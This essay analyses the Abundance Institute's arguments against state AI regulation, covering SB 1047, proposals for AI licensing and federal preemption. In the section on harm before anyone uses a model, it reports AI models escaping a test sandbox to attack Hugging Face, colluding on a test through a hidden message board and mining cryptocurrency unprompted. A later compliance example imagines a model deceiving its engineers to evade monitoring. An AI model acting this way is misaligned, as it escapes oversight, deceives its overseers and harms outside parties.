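# The Abundance Institute and its case against state AI regulation

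## The organization, its people and the legal terms of the dispute

The Abundance Institute is a think tank in Utah that works on public policy for new technologies, mainly artificial intelligence and energy. Christopher Koopman, a lawyer, founded and runs it. Neil Chilson, who trained as a computer scientist and a lawyer, heads its work on AI. The Institute generally holds that people should be free to build and sell a new technology without asking the government first, and that the law should deal with harms once someone can show them. On those grounds it opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most capable AI models. It also wants federal law to override state AI laws, and in 2025 it backed a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing them for some years.

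The argument focuses largely on the states because that is where legislators are introducing the bills. In a June 2025 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, *Neil Chilson Helps Turn Knowledge Into Benefits for Humanity*, Chilson said that state legislators had introduced about a thousand AI bills since January.

The Institute's page on a donation site, *Abundance Institute*, lists it as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit in Salt Lake City. Donors to such charities can deduct what they give. The organization can publish, testify and argue about policy, but it may not back candidates and can do only limited lobbying for or against particular bills. Its mission, according to the page, is to "create space for emerging technologies to grow, thrive, and reach their full potential".

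On its website, in a version from November 2024, the Abundance Institute blames fear for holding technology back, and proposes to find talented people, make the public mood more optimistic and shape policy before a technology goes mainstream. (That last item is easy to miss. The Institute wants regulators to wait, but it doesn't wait itself: it tries to reach legislators early and persuade them to leave room.)

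The Abundance Institute lists 2024 as its founding year on LinkedIn. That date fits the tax record, since Civic Intelligence, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax data, has a single filing for it, from 2024. In December 2024, City Journal (2024) introduced it to listeners as a new think tank. Secondary accounts that say "around 2023" may be counting some earlier paperwork, but the Institute's own date is the better one to use.

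In March 2025 the University of Utah announced a partnership with the Institute. The university's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* describes it as an affiliation with an independent nonprofit, which had a team of 12 at the time. The university provides credibility and access to researchers who have run into regulatory obstacles, and the Institute does the policy work, starting with AI and energy. The two are linked because AI needs a lot of electricity. Koopman says permitting a new power plant takes 5 to 15 years on average, and he expects AI to grow faster than plants can be permitted.

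Koopman says the Institute speaks for businesses and innovators "that don't exist yet", a phrase that also appears in Deseret News' *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute* (2025). They are an unusual group to represent because nobody can ask them what they want. A rule that would burden a future startup often burdens a large existing company too, so the Institute and that company can end up on the same side of a bill whatever the Institute's motives are.

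### From Mercatus to the Institute

Koopman began his career in the Washington area, where he was a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University in Virginia, and directed its technology policy program, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman*. His colleague Adam Thierer wrote *Permissionless Innovation* at Mercatus, the 2014 book that made the phrase a slogan for this way of thinking. In 2018 Koopman left for Utah, where he helped start the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University, and served as its executive director. The Institute was his next job. He told the University of Utah that he had grown tired of observing problems in technology policy and wanted to fix them, and that several others felt the same.

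Gyauch-Lewis (2024) writes in *The Abundance Agenda*, a hostile article for the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, that almost the whole staff had worked at the Utah State center. Biographies support this for the best-known names. Eli Dourado, the Institute's chief economist until he left for the research funder Astera, had been at both Mercatus and the Utah State center (Astera, *Eli Dourado*). Chilson was for a while both senior AI advisor to the Institute and senior research fellow at the center, according to an event biography, BBB National Programs' *Neil Chilson*.

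Chilson wrote software, then went to graduate school in computer science during the years of music file-sharing. While there, he got a cease-and-desist letter from a record company, and his interest in it helped push him toward law. He practiced telecommunications law for about eight years, then joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal agency for consumer protection and competition, where he worked for one of the commissioners and became chief technologist.

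Chilson's time at the FTC seems to have shaped his views. Much of the agency's work is applying a broad ban on unfair and deceptive conduct to what a company has already done, which is roughly how he would like the law to handle AI. He told Issues in Science and Technology that much of the AI debate repeats fights he has been in for 20 years over privacy, copyright, data security and misinformation.

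After the FTC, he went to Stand Together, a philanthropic network that the industrialist Charles Koch created. He led its technology policy work and related grant-making, according to Stand Together's *Neil Chilson*. He then moved to the Utah State center and later to the Institute. *About Neil* (2025), his witness biography for a House hearing, gives the same order.

Chilson's policy views draw on an older interest in complexity theory, the study of systems whose behavior is hard to predict from their parts. He considers society such a system. He argues that government can influence it but can't control it, and that officials who believe they have control can make the unintended consequences worse. He thinks some regulation is justified, for example when a factory pollutes a river and leaves other people to bear the cost. In that case, he thinks the law should put the cost on whoever can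 avoid the damage most cheaply.

Chilson spends most of his time working with legislators. Many state lawmakers are part-time, with few staff and short sessions, so he usually starts with a local think tank that already knows them. He also runs an exercise he calls AI legislative red teaming, borrowing a term from computer security. Each participant takes a role, such as a state attorney general or the head of an AI company or civil rights group, and writes down the most selfish motive that person could have. Everyone then looks for ways to use a real bill to serve that motive. He says the exercise teaches engineers in particular that law doesn't work like code.

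He does like some state laws. Utah set up what it calls a learning laboratory, where a company unsure how existing rules apply to its product can make an agreement with the state's Department of Commerce. The company gets some protection from surprise penalties, and the state gets assurances about how the company will proceed. The first participant made an app to support teenagers' mental health. The department used what it learned to draft a bill on such apps, and the legislature passed a version of it. He cites Colorado as a bad example. Its broad AI law was modeled on privacy statutes and the European Union's AI Act, and the state was still working out how to implement it.

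Taylor Barkley, the director of public policy, works on AI and on nuclear and geothermal energy. The Institute's 2024 staff page also lists outside fellows at universities, including Jane Bambauer of the University of Florida and John Villasenor of UCLA.

### Money

The 2024 filing that Civic Intelligence reproduces lists the Institute's revenue as $7,096,663 and its assets as $1,532,853. If the Institute started that year with nothing, it spent at least $5.5 million, a large budget for about a dozen people. The filing also gives its location as North Logan, next to Utah State University, rather than Salt Lake City.

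The institute's donors are not public. A charity of this type must make its annual return, Form 990, available to anyone who asks, but it may black out donors' names.

The staff's past jobs suggest possible donors to the Institute but don't establish who funds it now. Gyauch-Lewis reports that the Charles Koch Foundation and the Huntsman Foundation, the charity of a rich Utah Republican family, established the Utah State center with a joint donation. The article also places the Institute in the State Policy Network, a group of conservative think tanks. It sets out to expose the money behind groups like the Institute, but identifies no donor to the Institute itself. Foundations list their grants in their tax returns, so the Institute's donors are more likely to be found there.

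### The movement with the same name

Most people who know "abundance" as a political term know it from *Abundance*, the 2025 book in which the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson tell fellow liberals that rules from an earlier era now stop the country from building homes and clean energy. The Institute belongs to the same broad movement but is separate from their project.

*Varieties of Abundance* (Teles, 2025), by a political scientist who supports the abundance movement, shows how broad it is. Teles says everyone in the movement wants to solve problems by producing more and so reduce conflict over a fixed supply. They all see incumbents who manipulate the rules and a government too bound by procedure to do its job as obstacles. Beyond that, they differ widely. Teles identifies six varieties, from a socialist one that would free the state to build public works, through Klein and Thompson's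 liberal one, to a "Dark Abundance" close to the technology wing of the Trump coalition.

The Institute fits best in the variety that Teles calls Abundance Dynamism, which is close to libertarianism. Dynamists want as much room as possible for permissionless innovation and see regulation as the main reason progress has slowed. Teles links to an Institute article on nuclear power as an example of this argument. He warns that his categories are ideal types and don't always match particular organizations, but this one matches the Institute well. Dynamists differ from ordinary libertarians in wanting a small but capable state with well-paid staff, and Chilson's praise for the Utah Department of Commerce is closely in line with that view.

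While still at the Institute, Dourado defined abundance in City Journal almost entirely as growth in total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. If everyone worked twice as many hours, output would rise but total factor productivity wouldn't. By his figures, it grew about 2% a year in the United States from around 1920 to 1973, and a little over half a percent a year under President Biden. He attributes much of the slowdown to obstacles the country has imposed on itself.

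His favorite contrast is between rockets and nuclear reactors. SpaceX began its Starship program with a crude test vehicle that hopped a short way and landed, and the company learned from there. Nobody can do the same with a cheap trial reactor in the desert, because the builder needs a full license before the first experiment. He wasn't talking about AI, but his argument helps explain why people who think this way dislike licensing AI models before release.

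Others in the movement see AI very differently. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, James Pethokoukis (2026) complained in September about calls for a permanent ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, he attributed those calls to an aversion to risk and disruption on both the left and the right. This is an opponent's explanation, but he concedes in his title that the worry has found a home in the movement.

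Data centers have caused another split. Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, and Ed Tarnowski argue in R Street's *Abundance Democrats Have a Data Center Problem* (2026) that public hostility to data centers is a serious obstacle for the Democrats who had promised to start building again. So a politician's support for "abundance" is a poor guide to their position on AI rules.

The Abundance Institute and the Abundance and Growth Fund have similar names, but neither is part of the other. The Institute argues about policy, while the fund gives money away. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped create, launched the fund in March 2025 (Berger and Reid, 2025, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*). The parent has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and the $120 million is to last three years, according to the Revolving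 Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the abundance movement. The Institute and the fund's parent also differ in their outlooks on AI, as Open Philanthropy has long had a separate program on the potential risks of advanced AI.

### The legal terms

A generally applicable law covers everyone's conduct and doesn't single out AI. For example, a bank that turns down a loan applicant because of her race breaks fair lending law, whether a loan officer or a computer program made the decision. Much of the Institute's argument relies on such laws. Chilson complains that many of the state bills address problems that other law already covers, though he grants that some identify real gaps.

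AI laws often divide duties between a developer, who trains a model, and a deployer, who builds it into a product or uses it for some purpose. When a supermarket uses a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, the supermarket is the deployer and the company that trained the underlying model is the developer. One company can be both. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because the developer may not have known about the use that caused the harm, and the deployer may not know how the model works.

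A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as the newest model behind a popular chatbot. A legal definition has to be more precise, so laws often set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. SB 1047 set it at 10^26 operations. But a model above a fixed threshold may be ordinary a few years later.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The nutrition panel on a cereal box is the same in Ohio and Oregon because in 1990 Congress barred states from requiring a different one. Congress doesn't always go this far. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and states can and do set higher ones.

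A current AI example is the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by a Republican and a Democratic House member. According to *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* (Novak, 2026), it would have large developers keep the government informed about their frontier models and would limit what states may do.

A moratorium is a ban for a fixed period. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016, which is why home internet bills in most of the country include no sales tax on the connection. The AI moratorium of 2025 would have temporarily barred states from enforcing their own AI laws. Unlike federal food labeling law, which replaces state labels with a federal one, it offered no federal rules to replace the state laws, so only generally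 applicable laws would have remained.

The Institute makes two main claims. The first is that government should not regulate AI models in advance, but should act on particular uses and harms where existing law falls short. The second is that rules for AI should be national. In comments to the federal government, the Abundance Institute (2025) called the states' laws and bills a "patchwork of conflicting overregulation". A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone who wants strict controls on frontier models might well prefer one strict federal law to fifty state laws, while an opponent of any advance controls might still trust Utah to get the details right before Congress does.

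## The case against regulating AI models in advance

Under the precautionary principle, the law restricts a new technology until its makers show that it is safe enough. The United States treats new drugs this way. The Institute prefers the opposite default, permissionless innovation. The web developed under that default, so nobody needed a license to launch a search engine.

Use-based regulation targets the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. The law on kitchen knives, for example, punishes stabbings and leaves knife makers mostly alone. A law that makes campaigns label AI-generated political ads is use-based, while a law that makes developers test a model before release is not. Use-based regulation often goes together with permissionless innovation, but a state could require advance approval for one use of AI, such as software that reads X-rays, without regulating the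 underlying models.

The Institute wants the law to aim at uses and, for the most part, to wait for harm. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model is a general-purpose tool. The same one can translate a medical record or help write malware.
2. Harm arises when somebody uses the model for something, not when a developer trains it.
3. Developers can't foresee every use, so they can't vouch for all of them in advance.
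4. Delay has large costs that are hard to see, because the people a late product would have helped never find out.
5. Compliance favors large firms, which already employ the lawyers.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about use. If a model can do harm before anyone uses it, a law that regulates only uses will not cover that harm.

### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 is a good test of the argument because Institute staff criticized it in detail while its text was changing. Kohler (2024) notes in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that, unlike most state AI bills, the bill focused mainly on how companies develop models.

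California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to include tests for whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before release, the developer had to add safeguards, and it couldn't release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

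California Senate Bill 1047 did not require official approval. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) denied that the bill created a licensing regime, and Wiener made the same point to Representative Zoe Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He added that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended licensing. The bill was therefore mildly precautionary, because the developer judged its own model first and the state attorney general could sue later.

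### The four objections

In June 2024 Chilson, Barkley and eight others, including Thierer, signed a letter to Wiener. They objected first to the "limited duty exemption", which they saw as writing the precautionary principle into law. They argued that a developer would have to guarantee, before training a model, that nobody could misuse it, and could face criminal liability for other people's actions.

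Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on June 5, a developer could claim an optional exemption from most of the bill's duties by giving "reasonable assurance" that the planned model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to one. Under the bill's definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer who couldn't give that assurance could still train the model under a safety protocol, unless an unreasonable risk remained. Developers who claimed the exemption by a good-faith mistake stayed in compliance if they reported the mistake within 30 days of the end of training and switched the model off until they met the other duties.

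An earlier draft had come closer to demanding a guarantee, since developers had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. But the June 5 amendments struck those words. (The letter mentions the $100 million floor, which seems to have arrived in the same amendments, so its signers were probably working from the new text.)

The criminal liability was for perjury, because developers had to certify their compliance under oath. Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), addressed to two Silicon Valley investment firms, points out that perjury means knowingly lying, so a wrong prediction about a model doesn't qualify.

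On June 18, the Assembly committee proposed deleting the exemption, and the final bill didn't include it. This removed the provision the letter had attacked, but it made the bill more burdensome, because the exemption had been a way to avoid the bill's duties. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay broadly favorable to the bill, criticized the change for adding cost without improving safety.

The letter's objection about foresight had some merit. Under the June text, developers had to reason about a model that didn't exist yet, including what others might do by modifying it. Nathan Calvin, whose organization sponsored the bill, lists the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", removed the perjury penalty, and no longer required developers to specify their tests before training. They also limited civil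 penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, a commentary on the bill, reasonably concludes that developers didn't have to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution.

Chilson made a better argument in September 2024, in a comment he added to *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that companies would have to guess what a court would consider reasonable, and the safest guess would be to do what everyone else does. He argued that anyone who tried a new approach to safety would risk a huge liability, so safety practices would stop changing. The final bill lends this worry some support because one factor in judging a developer's care was how its protocol compared with those of its peers. But a superior protocol would have counted in the developer's favor.

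Reasonable care also poses a problem for the Institute, because it is the ordinary test in negligence law, one of the generally applicable laws the Institute would rely on instead. Wiener told the investors that people harmed by a model of any size can already sue its developer under such law. If the standard freezes safety practice, it does so even without SB 1047, though the bill would have given the attorney general more reason to investigate.

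The second objection was cost. The letter's signers expected developers to pay heavily to follow guidance from several bodies and to fund a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and they feared that startups would leave California or never form. The August amendments dropped that division and required developers only to consider outside guidance, not to implement it as the June text had. But the bill's final text raised some costs by requiring an outside audit every year from 2026.

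It's hard to see many startups paying them. A company had to spend over $100 million on computing power for one model, or over $10 million adapting one that the bill already covered, before it owed anything as a developer. Moving to Texas wouldn't have helped either, since the duties applied to anyone doing business in California. As for the idea that such rules protect big firms, Kohler reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed this one. (Anthropic gave it measured support.)

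The third objection, to the threshold itself, is the one the bill's text best supports. Suppose a company trains a model on $110 million worth of computing power, so the bill covers it. Six months later computing prices have fallen by 30%, and a rival repeats the same training run for $77 million. The bill doesn't cover the rival's model, even though it can do everything the first one can. The first company still has to comply for as long as it offers its model.

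The amendments didn't fix this. The June text used computing prices at the time of training and the August text used prices at the start of training, but neither recalculated the cost of old models at current prices. Wiener defended the 10^26 figure as a clear way to exclude models that testing had already shown to lack the dangerous capabilities, and a state agency could have changed that figure from 2027. But the agency couldn't have changed the $100 million threshold, which was adjusted only for inflation. As computing power got cheaper, increasingly capable models would have fallen below that threshold.

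One could reply that the first model to reach a given level of power deserves the most attention because nobody has experience with it. That reply works if the model turns out to be harmless, but if it turns out to be dangerous, the $77 million copy is just as dangerous. The objection therefore succeeds, but it supports covering more models, or measuring what they can do, at least as much as it supports dropping the bill.

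The last objection concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The signers granted that the bill banned no existing model, but predicted that it would gradually end open releases of models near the frontier. Lofgren agreed, arguing in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that developers who were liable for other people's misuse would stop releasing their models.

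Some critics also wrongly believed that developers would need a kill switch for copies on other people's computers. The June text already limited shutdown largely to machines held by the developer or a computing provider, and the August text limited it to what was "controlled by" the developer.

The liability complaint is harder to dismiss. The June text of SB 1047 required safeguards to stop anyone from using the model, or a modified version of it, to cause a catastrophe, but anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away. The August text limited liability to harms that the developer's own conduct caused or materially enabled, and excluded harms from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a judge would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer.

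The bill therefore meant testing and paperwork for a harmless open model, but it gave developers a strong reason not to release one that would help someone make a biological weapon. Whether that is a defect depends on whether anyone should release such a model. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who supported the bill, argued that open models carry risks of irreversible harm that terms of service can't prevent. The letter's signers had, in effect, already replied that safety researchers need open models too. They were right about that, and losing some of those models would have hurt the researchers' work.

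The sponsors argued more broadly that the large labs had already promised to do this kind of testing, first to the White House and then at an international meeting in Seoul. The bill would have held them to it. *SB 1047 is Amended*, by a critic who had opposed the bill from the start, calls even the amended version a light attack on foundations of the digital economy, and argues that its supporters hadn't met the high burden of proof required for such a step. This repeats the dispute over precaution, in which each side thinks the other should have to prove its case first.

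### Newsom's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* shares two concerns with the letter, that the bill based its threshold on cost and computation instead of actual risk and that it could curtail innovation. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which is close to the Institute's preference for rules on use.

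The Institute got the result it wanted, but the governor disagreed with much of its argument. He thought the bill covered too little as well as too much. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that the public could get a false sense of security. He didn't mention open-source models or criminal liability. He also rejected waiting for harm, writing that "safety protocols must be adopted." He added that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress didn't act, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models.

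### An FDA for AI

Pre-approval goes much further than SB 1047 because a government body would have to license each model before release. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe", as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for drugs. Chilson and Thierer replied in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*.

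Chilson and Thierer's main example is beta blockers, a class of heart drug. They say the FDA first approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite estimates that delays to these drugs cost thousands of lives a year. People blame officials when a drug they approved hurts someone, but almost nobody blames them for patients who died waiting, so officials err toward delay. Chilson and Thierer argue that the loss could be even larger with AI, because delaying one model delays its uses across the whole economy.

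Anyone who designs an approval system has to deal with the asymmetry of blame. But caution has also saved people. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up approval of thalidomide in the early 1960s, while the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

They also compare, a bit unfairly, the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. Most of those years go to research and trials, and the FDA usually reviews a standard application in about a year or less. Their concern about delay still holds, though, because a ten-month review would use up most of a model's useful life.

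Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA, argues that requiring approval helps create the market for new drugs as well as slowing it down. Because companies must run proper trials before they can sell a drug, doctors get evidence that sellers might otherwise never produce, and they become willing to prescribe new drugs. Chilson and Thierer account for the slowdown but not for this benefit.

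Yet Carpenter's work on AI gives Chilson and Thierer some support. In a 2024 paper, he and Carson Ezell found that drug-style approval fits frontier models poorly if lawmakers apply it simply, because the product is hard to define, the worst harms are deeply uncertain, and responsibility is spread over many companies. Carpenter and Ezell thought better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation might ease some of these problems. A regulator would first have to know what to test for, which is close to what Chilson and Thierer mean when they ask who defines "safety" and how long the proof takes.

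Chilson and Thierer also object, tentatively, on free speech grounds. They think licensing models sounds much like a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it is published, because models produce text and images. American courts are extremely suspicious of prior restraints. But testing whether a model can design a pathogen is quite different from having a censor read a manuscript. The argument would be stronger against a license that depended on the political opinions in a model's output.

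They do accept some government involvement before release: voluntary testing, shared standards, and early access for people who defend computer systems.

### The export-control order

The administration walked Hassett's remark back. Then, on Friday, June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls this an escalation in the use of export controls. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone.

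Chilson and Thierer had little sympathy for Anthropic, which they accuse of whipping up panic about AI. But in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* they objected strongly that a few officials had taken down a product millions of people were using without making their reasons public. The FDA is slow, they argued, but a company at least knows that it must apply. After this order, no lab could tell what might trigger the next one, so labs would hold new models back.

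The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the short-lived controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

Chilson and Thierer wanted Congress to respond with a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilians in charge. Notably, such a statute would, on its face, be a rule about models. They may have had in mind a law that mostly limits what the government can do, and the post doesn't say what the standards would be or what a developer would have to do. But the order had shown them that, without a statute on frontier models, officials can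 still improvise controls from powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

### Harm before anyone uses the model

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its most powerful model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased successor by having them hunt for software vulnerabilities, without guardrails, in a closed environment. According to ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), the models escaped, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts code for developers. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which evaluates new models, said the models understood that OpenAI didn't want this and did it anyway. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had caught a model trying to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

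These cases are a serious problem for the premise that harm arises only in use. The unreleased model had no customers and no deployer. OpenAI's testing could reasonably be called "use", but then use-based regulation would cover what developers do inside their own labs before release, which is most of what the Institute objects to in rules on models.

A better reply for a defender of the Institute's view is that existing law can deal with OpenAI's decision to remove the guardrails and have its models hack. If OpenAI was careless, Hugging Face could sue for negligence without any new statute.

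A law that waits for someone to show harm works for Hugging Face because Hugging Face was a victim that could find out what had happened. Other failures stay inside the AI company. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) describes OpenAI models that cheated together on a cybersecurity test in the spring and swapped notes on a secret message board, which staff took weeks to notice. Nobody outside the company could have sued over that, so such a law would not have applied.

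SB 1047 would have helped only in part. Its requirement to assess a model and add safeguards before use didn't cover testing. But its requirements to protect the model and write a safety protocol applied before training began, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a model acting on its own if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face met that standard.

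Chilson also wrote *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* criticizing the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to work on superhuman AI. Chilson describes their proposal as extreme and says it would effectively outlaw promising progress.

That is an objection to a halt, which SB 1047 would not have imposed. Wiener told Lofgren that extinction wasn't the bill's focus, and defended the bill by pointing to engineered pathogens and attacks on the power grid. The Assembly committee did mention extinction in its analysis, so critics had some reason to think the bill was about that. Someone who agrees with Chilson about superintelligence could still want a developer to check whether its next model can break into other companies' computers.

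## The case for one national rule in place of state laws

The Institute's argument for national rules starts from the fact that a company trains an AI model in one state and offers it in all of them, as Chilson (2026) points out in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*. If several states impose different duties, the company can't sensibly train a separate model for each, so it builds one model that meets the strictest rules. People in Ohio then get a product shaped by another state's legislature, which they had no vote in electing. Chilson calls this overreach without a democratic mandate.

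*Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025) quotes Chilson's reply to defenders of state lawmaking, who often call the states laboratories: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." Chilson gave the example of California's privacy agency, whose rules on automated decisions he thinks force national companies to reengineer their products.

This argument works better for some duties than for others. A company trains a model once, so a rule about training affects everyone who uses the model. But a company can show a chatbot disclosure only to users in Utah, and an employer can follow Colorado's hiring rules in Denver but not in Dallas. California's rules on automated decisions mostly govern how businesses use software, so they aren't Chilson's best example. A company may still choose to change its product everywhere because two versions cost more than one.

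Chilson also warns that no company can build products that comply with fifty legal regimes at once. This is in tension with his claim about the strictest state. If following the strictest state's rules satisfies all the others, a company has one set of rules to follow, although Congress didn't write it. Fifty regimes become a serious problem if two states have incompatible requirements, or if each state is strictest about something different and companies have to meet all the requirements combined.

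### The thousand bills

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state bills. Legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and over 800 more in 44 states and Washington, D.C., by March 2026, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read bills and checked other people's analyses to find out how many of these bills were duplicates, how many were really about AI and how many passed. In *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025), he reports that roughly 40% of the bills don't seem to be about AI, and that roughly 90% of the rest impose no specific requirements on AI developers. About 80% of proposed state bills never become law.

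Of 1,000 bills, about 600 concern AI, and about 60 of those put specific duties on developers. If these pass as often as other bills, about 12 would become law. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 of the bills proposed each year mattered for frontier development. He asked critics who think the laws would contradict each other to name the contradictions.

Later counts broadly support him. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a review for the Institute for Family Studies, reports that states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025, and that only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. Hayden also went through 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025. Many funded research, set up task forces or banned sexual deepfakes, and only 33, from 12 states, had rules specific to developers or deployers. (That last figure looks low, since the same review counts 69 consumer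 protection laws in 28 states, and many of those bind businesses that use AI.)

Some people who worry about a patchwork of state laws concede that most of the bills are not a concern. Dean Ball, who worked on technology policy in the Trump White House, thought only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) calls the vast majority of the 2025 bills harmless but argues that a patchwork is forming anyway.

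That is the right reply for the Institute. Chilson's argument about the strictest state requires only one strict state. A thousand bills were therefore never good evidence for it, and Adler's count doesn't refute it.

Privacy law shows how even a modest number of state laws can make full compliance difficult. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) counts 19 state privacy laws, each with its own requirements. A senior policy executive at a large technology company told its author that the company could defend itself legally but might never be "technically compliant". The executive is anonymous and had an interest in the matter, but the complaint is plausible.

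### One developer under three laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in spring 2028. By then, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will all apply in full. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue.

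Much of the work is the same in all three states. The developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model at release. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten topics for the framework, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats them almost word for word. Both define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. So the developer can write one framework and post it once.

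The main differences, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares duty by duty, are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | none | none | every year |
| Ownership filing with the state | none | every two years | every year |
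| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose that at 9 on a Monday morning the developer's engineers realize that the model has deceived them to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York and Illinois must have a report by 9 on Thursday morning, while California allows 15 days. (If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.) Illinois requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short plain description. On California's form, the developer gives the same information and says whether the incident involved its internal use of the model. The developer can send the same page to all three states on Thursday.

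None of the three laws requires something that another forbids, so the developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each duty. Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programs to need "only modest adjustments", apart from the audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard. The second description is closer to the truth, although the developer still has some extra paperwork.

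That weakens Chilson's argument about fifty regimes but gives equal support to his argument about the strictest state. Illinois has about 4% of the country's population, but its audit rule will apply to practically every large frontier developer, because none of them is likely to leave Illinois to avoid it. The audit may also be hard to arrange. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and that safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence.

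Whether Congress should stop Illinois is a separate question. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) review how Congress has dealt with outlier states and conclude that it should step in only when an outlier rule is also a bad one and has a real prospect of spreading. In 2014, for example, Vermont required labels on genetically modified food. Congress overrode the law less than a month after it took effect, but experts broadly agreed that such food posed no extra risk, and about half the states were considering similar labels.

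The Illinois audit will spread in practice, but it is harder to call a bad rule. The Great American AI Act, the bipartisan House draft, would itself require independent audits every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

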